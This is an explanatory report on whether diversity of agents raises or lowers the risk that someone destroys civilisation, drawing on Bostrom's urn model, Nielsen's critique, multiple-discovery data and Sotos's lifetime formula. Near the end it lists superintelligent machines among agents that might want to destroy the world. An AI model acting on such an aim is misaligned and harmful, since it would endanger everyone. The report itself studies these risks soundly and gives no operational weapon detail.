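# Would someone in a diverse civilisation destroy it, and does diversity protect against that?

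## The two claims and the terms they use

People who write about humanity's long-term survival treat diversity sometimes as a danger and sometimes as a protection. The first claim is that the more agents a civilisation contains, and the less alike they are, the more likely it is that one of them will find a way to destroy everyone and use it. An agent here is anything that decides for itself whether to act: a person, a group, a state, a colony on another planet or an AI system. The second claim is that diversity protects a civilisation, because many separate and dissimilar agents are hard to kill all at once, and some of them may notice an attacker in time to stop it. In this report, the second claim is called the maximum diversity defence.

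Both claims are about a world-destroying technology, meaning a method by which one agent or a small group could end civilisation or kill everyone. The first is about how likely somebody is to try using it, and the second is mostly about how likely an attempt is to succeed, so they do not flatly contradict each other. A civilisation that grows more diverse could see more attempts but a lower chance of each one succeeding, and whether it ends up safer depends on which changes faster.

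### Five links and four kinds of diversity

For a civilisation to die by the act of one of its own members, five things have to hold:

1. A method exists.
2. Someone finds it.
3. Someone uses it, on purpose or by mistake.
4. Its effects reach everyone.
5. Nobody stops it.

The catastrophe happens only if all five links hold, so its probability is the product of five probabilities, each conditional on the links before it. If each were one half, the product would be about 3 per cent. Even with a very strong argument for one link, such as that some madman would certainly use the weapon, the total can be low if another link is unlikely to hold.

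"Diversity" can mean at least four things, and they bear on different links.

Diversity of motives can affect whether anyone uses a method of destroying civilisation. Suppose ten thousand people know of such a method and all of them want long, comfortable lives. They may never use it, but someone might if the group also included one person who wanted revenge on the world.

Diversity of knowledge and methods affects finding. Two laboratories that read the same journals and own the same instruments tend to discover the same things, while a third with different training may discover something they both missed. It may also find a countermeasure, so this kind of diversity helps with stopping too.

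Diversity of location bears on reach: an infection that travels by ship does not arrive on an island where no ship calls.

Diversity of vulnerability means that different things can harm different agents. A blight that kills one variety of potato leaves a resistant variety alive in the same field. This diversity also limits reach, but it can break the chain at the first link, because if the inhabitants of a civilisation differ enough, there may be no single method that kills them all.

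The argument that diversity is dangerous rests on differences in motives and knowledge, while the argument that it protects rests largely on differences in location and vulnerability. It looks hard to keep the protective differences for long without the dangerous ones, since communities that live far apart and are built differently will probably also come to want and know different things.

### Bostrom's urn and the vulnerable world hypothesis

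*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known treatment of the danger. Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention, and it can't be put back once drawn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care or wise policy.

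The term "black ball" covers more than world-destroying technologies. Bostrom counts ideologies and institutional designs as technologies, and one of his cases is a much worse version of global warming, in which many ordinary people each do a little damage that adds up to ruin. The five links describe this case poorly because it has no single destroyer.

He knows of no human civilisation destroyed by its own inventions, but he suggests that European transoceanic travel and force projection amounted to a black-ball event for the indigenous populations of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The example is evidence both for and against diversity as a protection. Humanity as a whole survived, but distance protected those societies only until Europeans learned to cross it, and unequal knowledge then made the meeting deadly.

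The vulnerable world hypothesis is, informally, the hypothesis that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, Bostrom's claim is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he terms the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

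- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance.** There is no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems or protecting global commons, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
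- **Diverse motivations.** A large population of actors has a wide and recognisably human range of motives. Many act substantially from self-interest, and a few (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom's definition of the dangerous condition thus includes diversity of motives but not of location or vulnerability, so his hypothesis as worded does not account for how scattered or physically varied the population is.

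Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and claims only that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He does not think its truth would mean doom, because the "unless" clause leaves room for stronger policing and governance.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) describes a rough opposite of that hypothesis, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that even in the semi-anarchic default condition, it is extremely unlikely that anyone will attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. Nielsen sees a continuum of positions between the two hypotheses.

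On the first link, Nielsen used to think that physics determined whether a simple, ruinous method existed at a given level of technology. He now thinks that accidents of history matter too. For instance, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends on which antibodies the immune systems it encounters can make. Diversity of vulnerability can therefore affect whether such a method exists, before anyone searches for one.

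A method can also exist without anybody suspecting it. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, each grain thinly coated in an inert material. The inhabitants hardly know what fire is, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. A little oxygen and an intense spark could set the sands alight, and the magnesium would then keep burning in the carbon dioxide. This would seem absurd to the inhabitants until they had learned a great deal of chemistry. After that, the fire would be trivial to start.

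He also objects to the definition because terms such as "governance" and "diverse motivations" might have no clear meaning when applied to beings very unlike humans. This matters for any defence that appeals to very dissimilar agents, because Bostrom's third feature covers only a recognisably human spread of motives. A civilisation of humans, their altered descendants and machines could have a wider spread, and nobody knows how many of its members would want to destroy it.

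### Devastation is not extinction

Bostrom's paper defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts for more than a decade. With about eight billion people alive, that death toll would be about 1.2 billion, leaving nearly seven billion survivors.

He chose that threshold deliberately. He asks whether the consequences of staying in the semi-anarchic default condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it, and he thinks consequences well short of extinction would be. Even people highly suspicious of state surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

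An existential catastrophe is much worse, since it means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. Bostrom names a separate version of his hypothesis in which such a catastrophe occurs by default at some level of technology, but he mostly sets that version aside.

The maximum diversity defence is mainly about the second threshold, the end of civilisation. If fifteen of a hundred isolated settlements of equal size perished, Bostrom's test for devastation would be met, but the defence would still have worked because eighty-five would be left. Someone could therefore hold both the vulnerable world hypothesis, which concerns devastation, and Nielsen's friendly world hypothesis, which concerns the end of civilisation.

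Bostrom's main thought experiment follows this pattern. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. In his more pessimistic version, law and order collapse, factions fight nuclear civil wars, and the fighting may stop only once society is too damaged for anyone to build another bomb. This would devastate civilisation, but some people would survive and remember how the bombs work.

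### The arithmetic of many agents

Bostrom argues that the thought experiment ends badly almost as a matter of the law of large numbers. For any randomly chosen person there is some small chance of a motive for mass destruction, and with enough people small chances add up. The simplest way to write this down is to suppose that each of N agents has the same probability p of acting, and that each decides independently of the rest. One agent refrains with probability 1 − p. All of them refrain with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. So the chance that at least one acts is

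1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 1 in 10,000 the results are as follows.

| Number of agents (N) | Chance that at least one acts | Average number who act |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | about 63% | 1 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 10 |

The last column applies when one act is not enough to devastate civilisation. In the easy-bomb case, Bostrom doubts that a lone bomber could do so and worries that hundreds of people would each destroy a city. At p = 1 in 10,000, a population of about a million would include about a hundred such people. The middle column applies when a single act is enough, in which case, at the same p, a population of ten thousand agents is already too large.

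The probability p also needs a time period. If p is the chance per year, a hundred agents over a hundred years pose the same risk as ten thousand agents in one year, again about 63 per cent. Unless p falls, having few agents only delays the destruction.

Independence is the weakest of the assumptions. If all the agents were perfect copies in identical circumstances, they would all act or all refrain, and the chance of an attack would stay at 1 in 10,000 however many there were. Real agents fall somewhere between perfect copies and fully independent agents. Greater diversity of motives makes them more independent, and it may also raise p for the most extreme among them.

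More important for the dispute, the formula covers only the third link and applies only if every agent already has the method. To account for reach and stopping, let q be the chance that an act, once committed, reaches everyone and nobody stops it. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of losing everyone is 1 − (1 − pq)^N. In the bottom row of the table, where an attempt is all but certain, setting q at 1 in 1,000 lowers the chance that everyone dies to about 1 per cent.

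In these terms, the defence assumes that q shrinks at least as fast as N grows. Ten times as many agents with the same p don't raise the overall risk if each attempt becomes ten times less likely to succeed. The assumption fails if attempts don't succeed or fail independently, for example because one method gets past every barrier at once. A long run of failed attempts with other methods would then be poor evidence of safety.

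### One supreme power or several

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. A democratic world government or a global dictatorship could be a singleton. In a multipolar world, several independent agents hold power and none can overrule the rest.

The two terms differ in who can intervene, not in how many agents there are in total. A singleton might rule ten billion people with every kind of motive, and N in the formula would still be ten billion. Part of a singleton's safety also comes from its definition, since a world government that a lone attacker could take by surprise and destroy would not have been a singleton.

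A multipolar world need not be semi-anarchic, because a few great powers could each police their own territory closely and keep reliable agreements with one another.

### What Dyson meant by "maximum diversity"

The words "maximum diversity" come from the physicist Freeman Dyson, though the defence does not seem to be his. He gave the Gifford Lectures at Aberdeen in 1985 and, according to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, reworked and expanded them into the book *Infinite in All Directions* (1988). *Freeman Dyson's Disturbing Scientific Theology* (Horgan, 2024) quotes the book's statement of the "principle of maximum diversity", which holds that physical law and the starting state of the universe are set to make it "as interesting as possible". Life is therefore possible but not too easy. Whenever things grow dull, something turns up to challenge us, and Dyson's examples include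 comet impacts, plagues, weapons and nuclear fission. He writes, "In the end we survive, but only by the skin of our teeth."

On Dyson's principle, an interesting universe keeps producing threats, and he offers no mechanism by which variety would protect anyone from them. The principle is therefore not an argument that diversity protects a civilisation, and if anything it suggests the opposite. When Horgan asked him about it in 1993, Dyson called it "just a poetic fancy", a disclaimer Horgan found frustrating and even disingenuous.

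Dyson plainly believed that diversity is good in itself. In his outline of the Gifford Lectures *In Praise of Diversity* (1985), he names preserving and fostering it as the great goal he would like to see in ethics and in political institutions. The outline comes close to a claim about survival only once, in the lecture on why life is so complicated, where he observes that life tends to become "more resilient and less brittle" as its structure grows looser and more tolerant of errors. He extends this to ecology, economics and cultural history, but only as an analogy. Tolerating random errors also differs from resisting an enemy who is looking for the weak point.

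Dyson had come closer in an earlier book, *Disturbing the Universe* (1979). He imagines humanity as a million species spread through the galaxy and writes that "there is safety in numbers". He expects some species to go mad, rule empires of their own and cause strife and suffering, but he thinks the sane species will outlast them over time. Michael McNeil quoted the passage when he posted Dyson's 1972 lecture on space colonies to Usenet, an early internet discussion network.

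That is the maximum diversity defence in outline, at least for diversity of location, though Dyson asserts it without arguing for it. It also depends on a condition he states one sentence earlier, that we shall play God "only as local deities and not as lords of the universe". Natural selection can weed out a mad species only if the other species survive its worst act.

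## Whether many different searchers would find a destructive method

Before a mad species or a mad person can destroy a civilisation, somebody has to find a method that works. A civilisation with many kinds of searcher seems more likely to find one than a civilisation with few. How much more likely depends on whether different kinds of searcher look in different places, and on whether such a method exists.

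### The completion conjecture

The most general reason to expect someone to find a destructive method is the technological completion conjecture, which does not depend on diversity. Bostrom proposed it in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The conjecture therefore implies that if a way to kill everyone is possible and counts as an important basic capability, someone will eventually have it.

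The conjecture is more plausible than it may first sound because it is about capabilities, not particular machines. A society that refuses to fund one line of work may reach the same capability by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected line so easy that a tiny effort is enough. On this view, research policy can delay a capability but can't prevent it permanently.

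Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop, even with indefinitely long effort. Or people might be able to develop the technology but never do so, for example because restraint succeeds, while research continues elsewhere. One can also accept the conjecture and expect research to stop before it is complete.

The conjecture does not depend on the number of searchers. It implies that a single research institute with unlimited time would find everything that a million rival institutes would, only later. If the conjecture is strictly true, diversity of knowledge and methods affects when a destructive method arrives, and whether defences against it arrive first, but not whether it arrives. Diversity can determine whether a method arrives only if the conjecture is false for some ideas, which a uniform community would never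 find.

### How often people find the same thing twice

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray. Sociologists have collected such coincidences for a century as evidence that inventions do not depend on any one inventor. According to AcaWiki's summary, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) and concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, though nobody can know it in advance.

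The sociologist Robert Merton had 261 examples of multiple discovery by 1961, according to Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

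He also made a bolder claim, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, if only one person made a discovery, someone else would have made it had that person not done so first. John Hedley Brooke counts scientists' concern for priority among the more plausible arguments for this, since researchers would have little reason to hurry if they thought nobody else was close. But the claim is hard to test, because a defender can say of any lone discovery that others would have made it later. The case of the physicist Henry Cavendish comes closer to a test, because many of his discoveries remained unknown after he died and other people made them again.

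A list of coincidences also has no denominator. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that do have one:

- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already anticipated their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk was about 2.5 per cent per project.
- In structural biology, where teams deposit their models of proteins in a common data bank before publication, 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.
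- The US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first between 1998 and 2014. Set against about 6.3 million successful applications, that is 0.02 per cent.

These figures are far too low for "someone else will find it" to be true of ideas in general. Suppose a researcher drops an idea, and each year there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance that somebody else publishes it. After twenty years, the chance that nobody has published it is still between 54 and 67 per cent.

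More people pursue important ideas, so those ideas are less likely to go unfound. In one data set, the most popular cluster of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median cluster. Clancy calculates that if the yearly chance of someone finding an idea is 10 per cent instead of 2 or 3, the chance that it goes unfound for twenty years falls to 12 per cent. Potter looked only at important inventions, about 190 of them from 1800 to 1970, and found more than one effort at the same invention in 105 cases (55 per cent). In 72 cases (38 per cent), more than one effort succeeded or nearly did.

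Potter's two totals differ because people disagree about what counts as the same discovery. Julius Lilienfeld patented something like the transistor in 1926, but he probably never built one and almost certainly couldn't have with the materials of his day. Potter includes him because the mechanism could plausibly have worked. Whether discoveries were independent is just as hard to judge. Thomas Hancock developed a way to vulcanise rubber, but apparently only after he had obtained a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Michaël Bikard finds "twins" among scientific papers by looking for pairs that later authors keep citing together, and he admits in INSEAD Knowledge that some twins are more alike than others.

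The dispute over whether two discoveries count as the same matters less for world-destroying technologies than for patents or prizes, because two different methods that could each kill everyone are both dangerous, even if only one person finds each. Counts of multiple discovery are more useful for judging what happens when one finder keeps a method secret. If a rival is a few months behind, secrecy achieves almost nothing, but if nobody else is looking for the idea, it might stay secret for decades.

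A destructive method could be of either kind. Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance people see only afterwards, since few people are working on them. Mark Lemley similarly says in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that one-off inventions often come from an accident or an error in an experiment. Potter is less sure that such ideas get missed, because his list includes some inventions whose importance nobody saw at first, but he calls this weak evidence. A destructive method that nobody suspects would be fragile in Clancy's sense, but only until a rumour of it got out.

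### Different searchers and extra searchers

Wars have occasionally split science into separate communities, and these splits give some idea of what diversity of knowledge adds. After the First World War began, scientists' citations of work from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent relative to their pre-war share. Clancy reports that the titles of papers on the two sides grew less alike every year until the war ended. The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. When it ended, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

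Over longer periods, separate communities may converge on the same technologies. Kevin Kelly, in *Progression of the Inevitable*, points out that continents with slow or no contact in ancient times developed technologies in much the same order. Clancy guesses that if history ran again, the trunk of human knowledge would grow back in much the same shape, but the branches and twigs would not. If so, separate communities would add most to the search for methods on the twigs.

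Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004) presents the best-known model of why a different searcher can help a group more than another good one. In the model, searchers look for a high value among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each searcher's rule is three different step lengths, none longer than 12, in a fixed order. A searcher with the rule 3, 7, 10 looks three places ahead, then seven, then ten. It moves whenever it finds a higher value, and it stops when none of the three steps would reach one.

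Hong and Page scored each searcher by the average value of the points where it stopped. They compared a team of the ten best scorers with a team of ten random searchers. Each team worked in relay. Each member started where the previous one had got stuck, and the team stopped when no member could find a better point. On average, the random team reached a slightly higher value. The best scorers tended to have similar rules and so to get stuck in the same places.

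In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised this work, mainly a theorem that Hong and Page offered alongside the simulation. The theorem assumes that at every point short of the best one, some searcher in the pool can make an improvement. It also draws the "best" team from a pool so large that the team's members are all copies of the single best searcher. A big enough random team then always finds the best point, while the copies get stuck wherever the original does. Thompson argued that the result follows almost immediately from the assumptions and has no bearing on real groups of people. She also thought that randomness rather than diversity explained the simulation's results.

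Her objection counts against using the theorem to show that a diverse civilisation must find a fatal method, because the assumption that some searcher can always get further is most of what such an argument would have to prove. The model still illustrates the weaker claim that ten copies of one searcher find no more than one does, and that a searcher with a different rule may get past a point where all the others stop.

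Real searchers resemble one another, which lowers the chance that at least one of them will find a given method. Suppose a hundred laboratories each have a 2 per cent chance of finding it. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87 per cent. If they belong to five independent schools of thought, and the members of each school always find or miss the same things, the chance is only about 10 per cent.

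The record of simultaneous discovery suggests that such clustering is common. Merton took simultaneous discoveries as evidence that scientists far apart respond to much the same social and intellectual forces, and Potter notes that inventors all draw on the same materials and techniques. The evidence that makes discovery look inevitable therefore also shows that many searchers duplicate each other's work. It supports the view that somebody will find whatever lies where everyone is already looking, but gives much less support to the idea that a large population looks everywhere.

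### Searching with understanding

Nielsen says that dangerous new weapons generally come from better understanding that directs a search, and seldom from chance. He therefore finds a serious flaw in the otherwise partly reasonable argument that if an easy way to destroy everything existed, chance would probably have hit on it already and nobody would be here. His example is Ice-9, an imaginary destabilising state of water. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random jostling on Earth have tried only an infinitesimal fraction of them. Somebody who understands water deeply could go straight to the arrangements most likely to cause trouble.

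On his planet of magnesium sands, a single chemist could work out how to start the fatal fire, perhaps while looking for something harmless, even though a large population trying things at random might never start it.

Finding a destructive method can depend more on what kinds of knowledge the searchers have than on how many searchers there are. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, speaking "as an expert in explosives". He had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. A thousand more people with his training would probably have been no better at seeing that the bomb would work, but a few people who understood nuclear chain reactions could see it.

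In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a simple, cheap method that would let an individual or small group with a typical education do catastrophic damage to humanity. He thinks people are likely to find one some day if discovery continues under existing institutions. He doesn't argue for this in detail because he thinks that would mean conveying the intuitions of an entire scientific culture. He suspects that physicists and chemists have a better sense than economists of how much potential lies hidden in matter. His forecast is therefore an informed hunch, and people with other training don't share it.

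### There may be nothing to find

The chance that someone finds a destructive method can't be higher than the chance that one exists. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that one exists, and that each of a thousand independent searchers would have a 1 per cent chance of finding it if it did. At least one of them would almost certainly find an existing method, so the overall chance of discovery would be just under 50 per cent. Adding a million more searchers could not raise it above 50 per cent.

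A long search that finds nothing should also lower our estimate of the probability that a destructive method exists. If we start again at 50 per cent, and the search so far had a 90 per cent chance of finding a method if one existed, its failure lowers the probability to about 9 per cent (0.05 divided by 0.55).

A failed search is evidence against a destructive method only if the search could have succeeded. On the magnesium planet, centuries of failure before anyone understood chemistry would have provided almost no evidence either way, because the inhabitants would have failed whether or not their sands could burn. The same caution applies to taking comfort from our own history. Scientists have never looked systematically for ways to end civilisation, and we may still lack much of the understanding such a search would need.

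### Easy nukes and the trouble with secrets

Suppose the method exists and one careful person finds it first. The first half of Bostrom's thought experiment about easy nuclear bombs is about whether that person could keep it secret. The finder is Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In real history he tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on the subject. In the story he tries this too, but few will listen if he doesn't explain why they should stop, and if he does explain, more people will know the secret.

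So he goes to the government, which bans nuclear physics outside a few secure facilities. The government can't explain its reasons in detail. University departments close, and the physicists who have lost their field wonder what the danger could be. Some of them work it out. Some of those tell colleagues to impress them, and the colleagues pass it on. An opponent of the ban may publish the secret to prove that the ban is useless. Careless or disgruntled employees leak details, and spies carry the secret abroad. Even if none of this happened, scientists in other countries would discover the idea themselves.

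Each of these leaks depends on a different human weakness, and any one of them is enough to reveal the secret. Diverse motives can therefore help a method spread long before anyone wants to use it. Vanity or a sincere belief in open science can lead someone to leak it, just as malice can. Bostrom concludes that censorship is "at best a stopgap measure".

How long the gap lasts depends on how hard the secret is to reconstruct. The Soviet Union was a well-funded state that knew an atomic bomb could be built. With the help of spies, it tested its first one four years after the United States used two. Bostrom cites an estimate that it would have needed another year or two without espionage.

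Sometimes a hint is enough for someone to find a destructive method. Nielsen recalls that the weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee how little a crude bomb would require, but held back some of the details. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out the design. Since then, people have been protected because the nuclear material is hard to make and under international control. That protection is missing by stipulation in the easy-nukes story, so the story shows how badly secrecy works when it is the only protection.

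### Cases where people held back

The claim that "someone always will" is stronger than the evidence for it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, lists potentially profitable technologies that people have largely left alone, including human cloning and geoengineering. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that people underestimate how often states and scientists have turned away from promising technologies, partly because unbuilt technologies are easy to overlook.

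These cases refute "always", but in most of them people held back from building or using something, not from learning how. Biologists, for example, know roughly how to clone a person. Restraint has also been easier because the work takes skilled people and costly equipment, and others would probably notice it. If anyone could try a method at home, preventing its use would require restraint from everyone who knew of it.

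Scientists raised the dangers of mirror life before anyone could build it. A mirror organism would be made of mirror images of the molecules that known life uses. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life themselves, published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in *Science*. They faced the same dilemma as Szilard and chose to explain the danger publicly. They warned that mirror bacteria might evade the natural defences of people, animals and plants, and argued that nobody should create them unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe.

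They also judged that making such an organism was probably at least ten years away and would take large investments. By that estimate, scientists in 2026 are holding back from something none of them could do yet. The case is good evidence that researchers will give up an attractive goal when the danger is plain early on, but it can't yet show that they would keep refusing once the work became cheap.

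Bostrom thinks a general halt to technological development is unrealistic, and that the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he favours avoiding particularly dangerous directions and slowing them relative to protective work. He revises his urn metaphor to allow for this. The balls now have textures that give some clue to their colour, and elastic bands join some of them, so pulling out one drags others along. The textures make restraint possible, because people can avoid only what they recognise as dangerous, but the bands limit it, since a forbidden discovery may come attached to a permitted one. The hand in the urn represents a crowd of prospectors after "gold and glory, and citations", any of whom may ignore the clues.

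### Whether a singleton would find it too

The completion conjecture assumes only that development continues, so it applies equally to a world of rivals and to a singleton that does research. The singleton might search less widely, since laboratories with a single funder can come to share its blind spots. But it could deliberately set up dissimilar teams and keep a common record of what each had tried, so they wouldn't repeat one another's work. There is no obvious reason to expect it to miss a fatal method forever.

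A world government can leave a dangerous line of work alone without fearing that a rival will take it up. But it must first recognise the danger, and a world government on the magnesium planet would have had no more reason than anyone else to forbid chemistry.

Bostrom notes that a civilisation which obtains a capability need not use it in any particular way, or at all. For example, by his count in 2019, nine states had nuclear weapons, and nobody had used one in war since 1945. Once someone finds a destructive method, it can spread to people who could never have found it themselves, but using it takes a separate decision by someone who has it. If a singleton found a fatal method and kept it secret, only its leaders and the staff who knew of the method could decide to use it. If a laboratory in a multipolar world published the same method, anyone able to follow the instructions could make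 that decision.

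## Whether someone would use it on purpose

If instructions for killing everyone became public, civilisation would last only as long as everybody able to follow them either chose not to or failed. Nearly everybody would choose not to, so the danger comes from the rest, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". He argues that people's characters and circumstances vary so much that, however reckless, immoral or self-defeating an action is, some fraction of people would take it.

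*Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) compares two imaginary worlds. In the first, almost every citizen has access to many kinds of world-destroying weapon, but the citizens are pacifists. In the second, there is only one such weapon and only a quarter of the population can get it, but the inhabitants are psychopaths. Because of this difference in character, the second world doesn't look safer, even though a smaller share of its people have access to a weapon. Any estimate of the danger therefore needs both the number of agents who have the means and the likelihood that each would use them.

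### How easy an act must be to count

In Bostrom's terms, a world has a Type-1 vulnerability if some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, actors in the apocalyptic residual are extremely likely to devastate civilisation. A technology that does more damage per act can be harder to use and still create a Type-1 vulnerability.

Bostrom illustrates this by varying his story about easy nuclear bombs. If anyone could make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would clearly be vulnerable. If it took five semi-skilled people a year to make one bulky and fairly weak bomb, the world might not be, because most cities would probably escape. But if the same five people could instead spend their year making a biological agent that would kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably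 fall within a few years, because only one group would need to succeed.

Reaching his threshold for devastation would take 1,200 attacks that each killed a million people, but only two that each killed 600 million.

Hundreds of destroyed cities would still leave survivors elsewhere, so extinction does not add up in this way. The people who would destroy a city also differ from those who would kill everyone. Bostrom's list of reasons for destroying a city includes ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity. An extortionist needs survivors to pay, and most people who want revenge have particular enemies. The residual for a weapon that destroys one city is therefore probably much larger than the one for a method that kills everyone.

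### When ordinary motives are enough

Some of Bostrom's vulnerabilities don't require an apocalyptic residual. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it. His main example is a nuclear "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had a reasonably secure ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because an attacker could not expect to find all the other side's submarines. Bostrom imagines a history in which submarines were easy to track, missile launches were hard to detect, and whoever struck first came through relatively unharmed.

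Some invented numbers show why that would be so dangerous. Suppose a country loses nothing in peace, 100 units if it suffers a surprise attack, and 10 if it strikes first. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 times the probability that its rival will strike, so striking first looks better once it puts that probability above 10 per cent. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side's fear gives the other a reason to attack. If the victim could always retaliate, the country would also lose 100 by striking first, and waiting would never be the worse choice.

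Profit, like fear, is an ordinary motive that could lead to such an attack. Bostrom also imagines new technology making land or other resources so valuable that a state could gain from a large nuclear assault.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom's example is a hypothetical version of global warming in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, and temperatures rise by 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3. People drive because it is convenient, not because they want to cause that warming, and the harm would be negligible if only a small fraction of them had that incentive.

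Making everyone's motives more alike would therefore not remove these dangers, because a population with identical, normal motives could still ruin itself. In the first-strike case, two agents are enough. But self-interest limits what such agents aim for. A state that strikes first to survive has no use for a weapon that kills its own citizens, so it would kill everyone only if it misjudged the effects.

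### From motives to a lifetime

The physician John Sotos used the two numbers, access and motive, to estimate how long a civilisation lasts in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). Let N be the number of people with access to a biological technology that could end civilisation, and p the yearly probability that any one of them uses it. The civilisation's expected lifetime L then has an upper limit:

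L < 1 / (N × p)

It is only an upper limit because other disasters could end the civilisation sooner.

Suppose a million people have access, and each has a 1 in 100 million chance per year of using it. The total risk is then about 1 per cent a year, and the expected wait is about a century. The median wait is shorter, about 69 years, because a few civilisations last a very long time and raise the average. For the expected wait to be a million years with the same number of people, each person's yearly chance would have to be 1 in a trillion.

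Sotos estimated that human civilisation has a median survival time of decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about people's motives. He based the technological input on data from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Those data can indicate roughly how many people work in relevant fields, but not whether any of them has, or could find, a method that would end civilisation. His estimate therefore assumes the first two links of the chain.

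The model is also a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations when there should be many. Half of all civilisations die within one median lifetime, half of the rest within the next, and so on. After 80 median lifetimes, only about 1 in 10^24 is left. In the example above, that would take about 5,500 years.

Joshua Cooper had already made a bolder claim in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). He argued that every community of organisms that reaches its space-faring age will almost immediately use its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and will then destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. Sotos uses a rate instead of claiming there are no exceptions, which makes it easier to see what the conclusion depends on.

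The rate can explain an empty sky only if it stays high for thousands of years in practically every civilisation. If one civilisation in a thousand learned to prevent such acts before anyone committed one, about 10^21 out of 10^24 would survive, instead of one. Sotos also has to assume that civilisations everywhere develop advanced biotechnology before they start colonising other stars on a large scale.

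The forecast for a single civilisation is just as sensitive to the rate. The table starts from the example's risk of 1 per cent a year.

| What changes | Chance of surviving 100 years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 37% |
| The yearly risk doubles every ten years | practically zero |
| The yearly risk halves every ten years | about 87% |
| Only one attempt in 100 succeeds | about 99% |

If the risk keeps halving, nearly all of the danger falls in the first few decades, and the chance of surviving forever is also about 87 per cent. So someone is certain to try eventually if the rate stays constant, but not necessarily if it falls. The maximum diversity defence applies to the last row, since Sotos's formula counts every use of the technology as the end of civilisation.

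### People who have wanted it

Torres points out that most terrorists would not want to destroy the world, because their goals require people to survive. The Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. The same is true of most states, since a regime that wants to stay in power needs a population to govern.

Torres lists five kinds of agent that might want to do it:

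- apocalyptic terrorists, who believe that only destroying the world will save it
- ecoterrorists who think the biosphere can't survive unless humans die out
- negative utilitarians, who think that morality is about minimising suffering and might conclude that a world without people would contain the least
- "idiosyncratic" agents, such as school shooters, who want to kill as many people as possible before they die
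- superintelligent machines

The list describes types of people, not how many belong to each. The same writer's 2018 survey of real people who had wished for the end of humanity or civilisation was also qualitative, so it doesn't supply a value for p. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) give only a rough number in *Existential Terrorism*. They think it almost certain that at least a handful of eight billion people will decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems.

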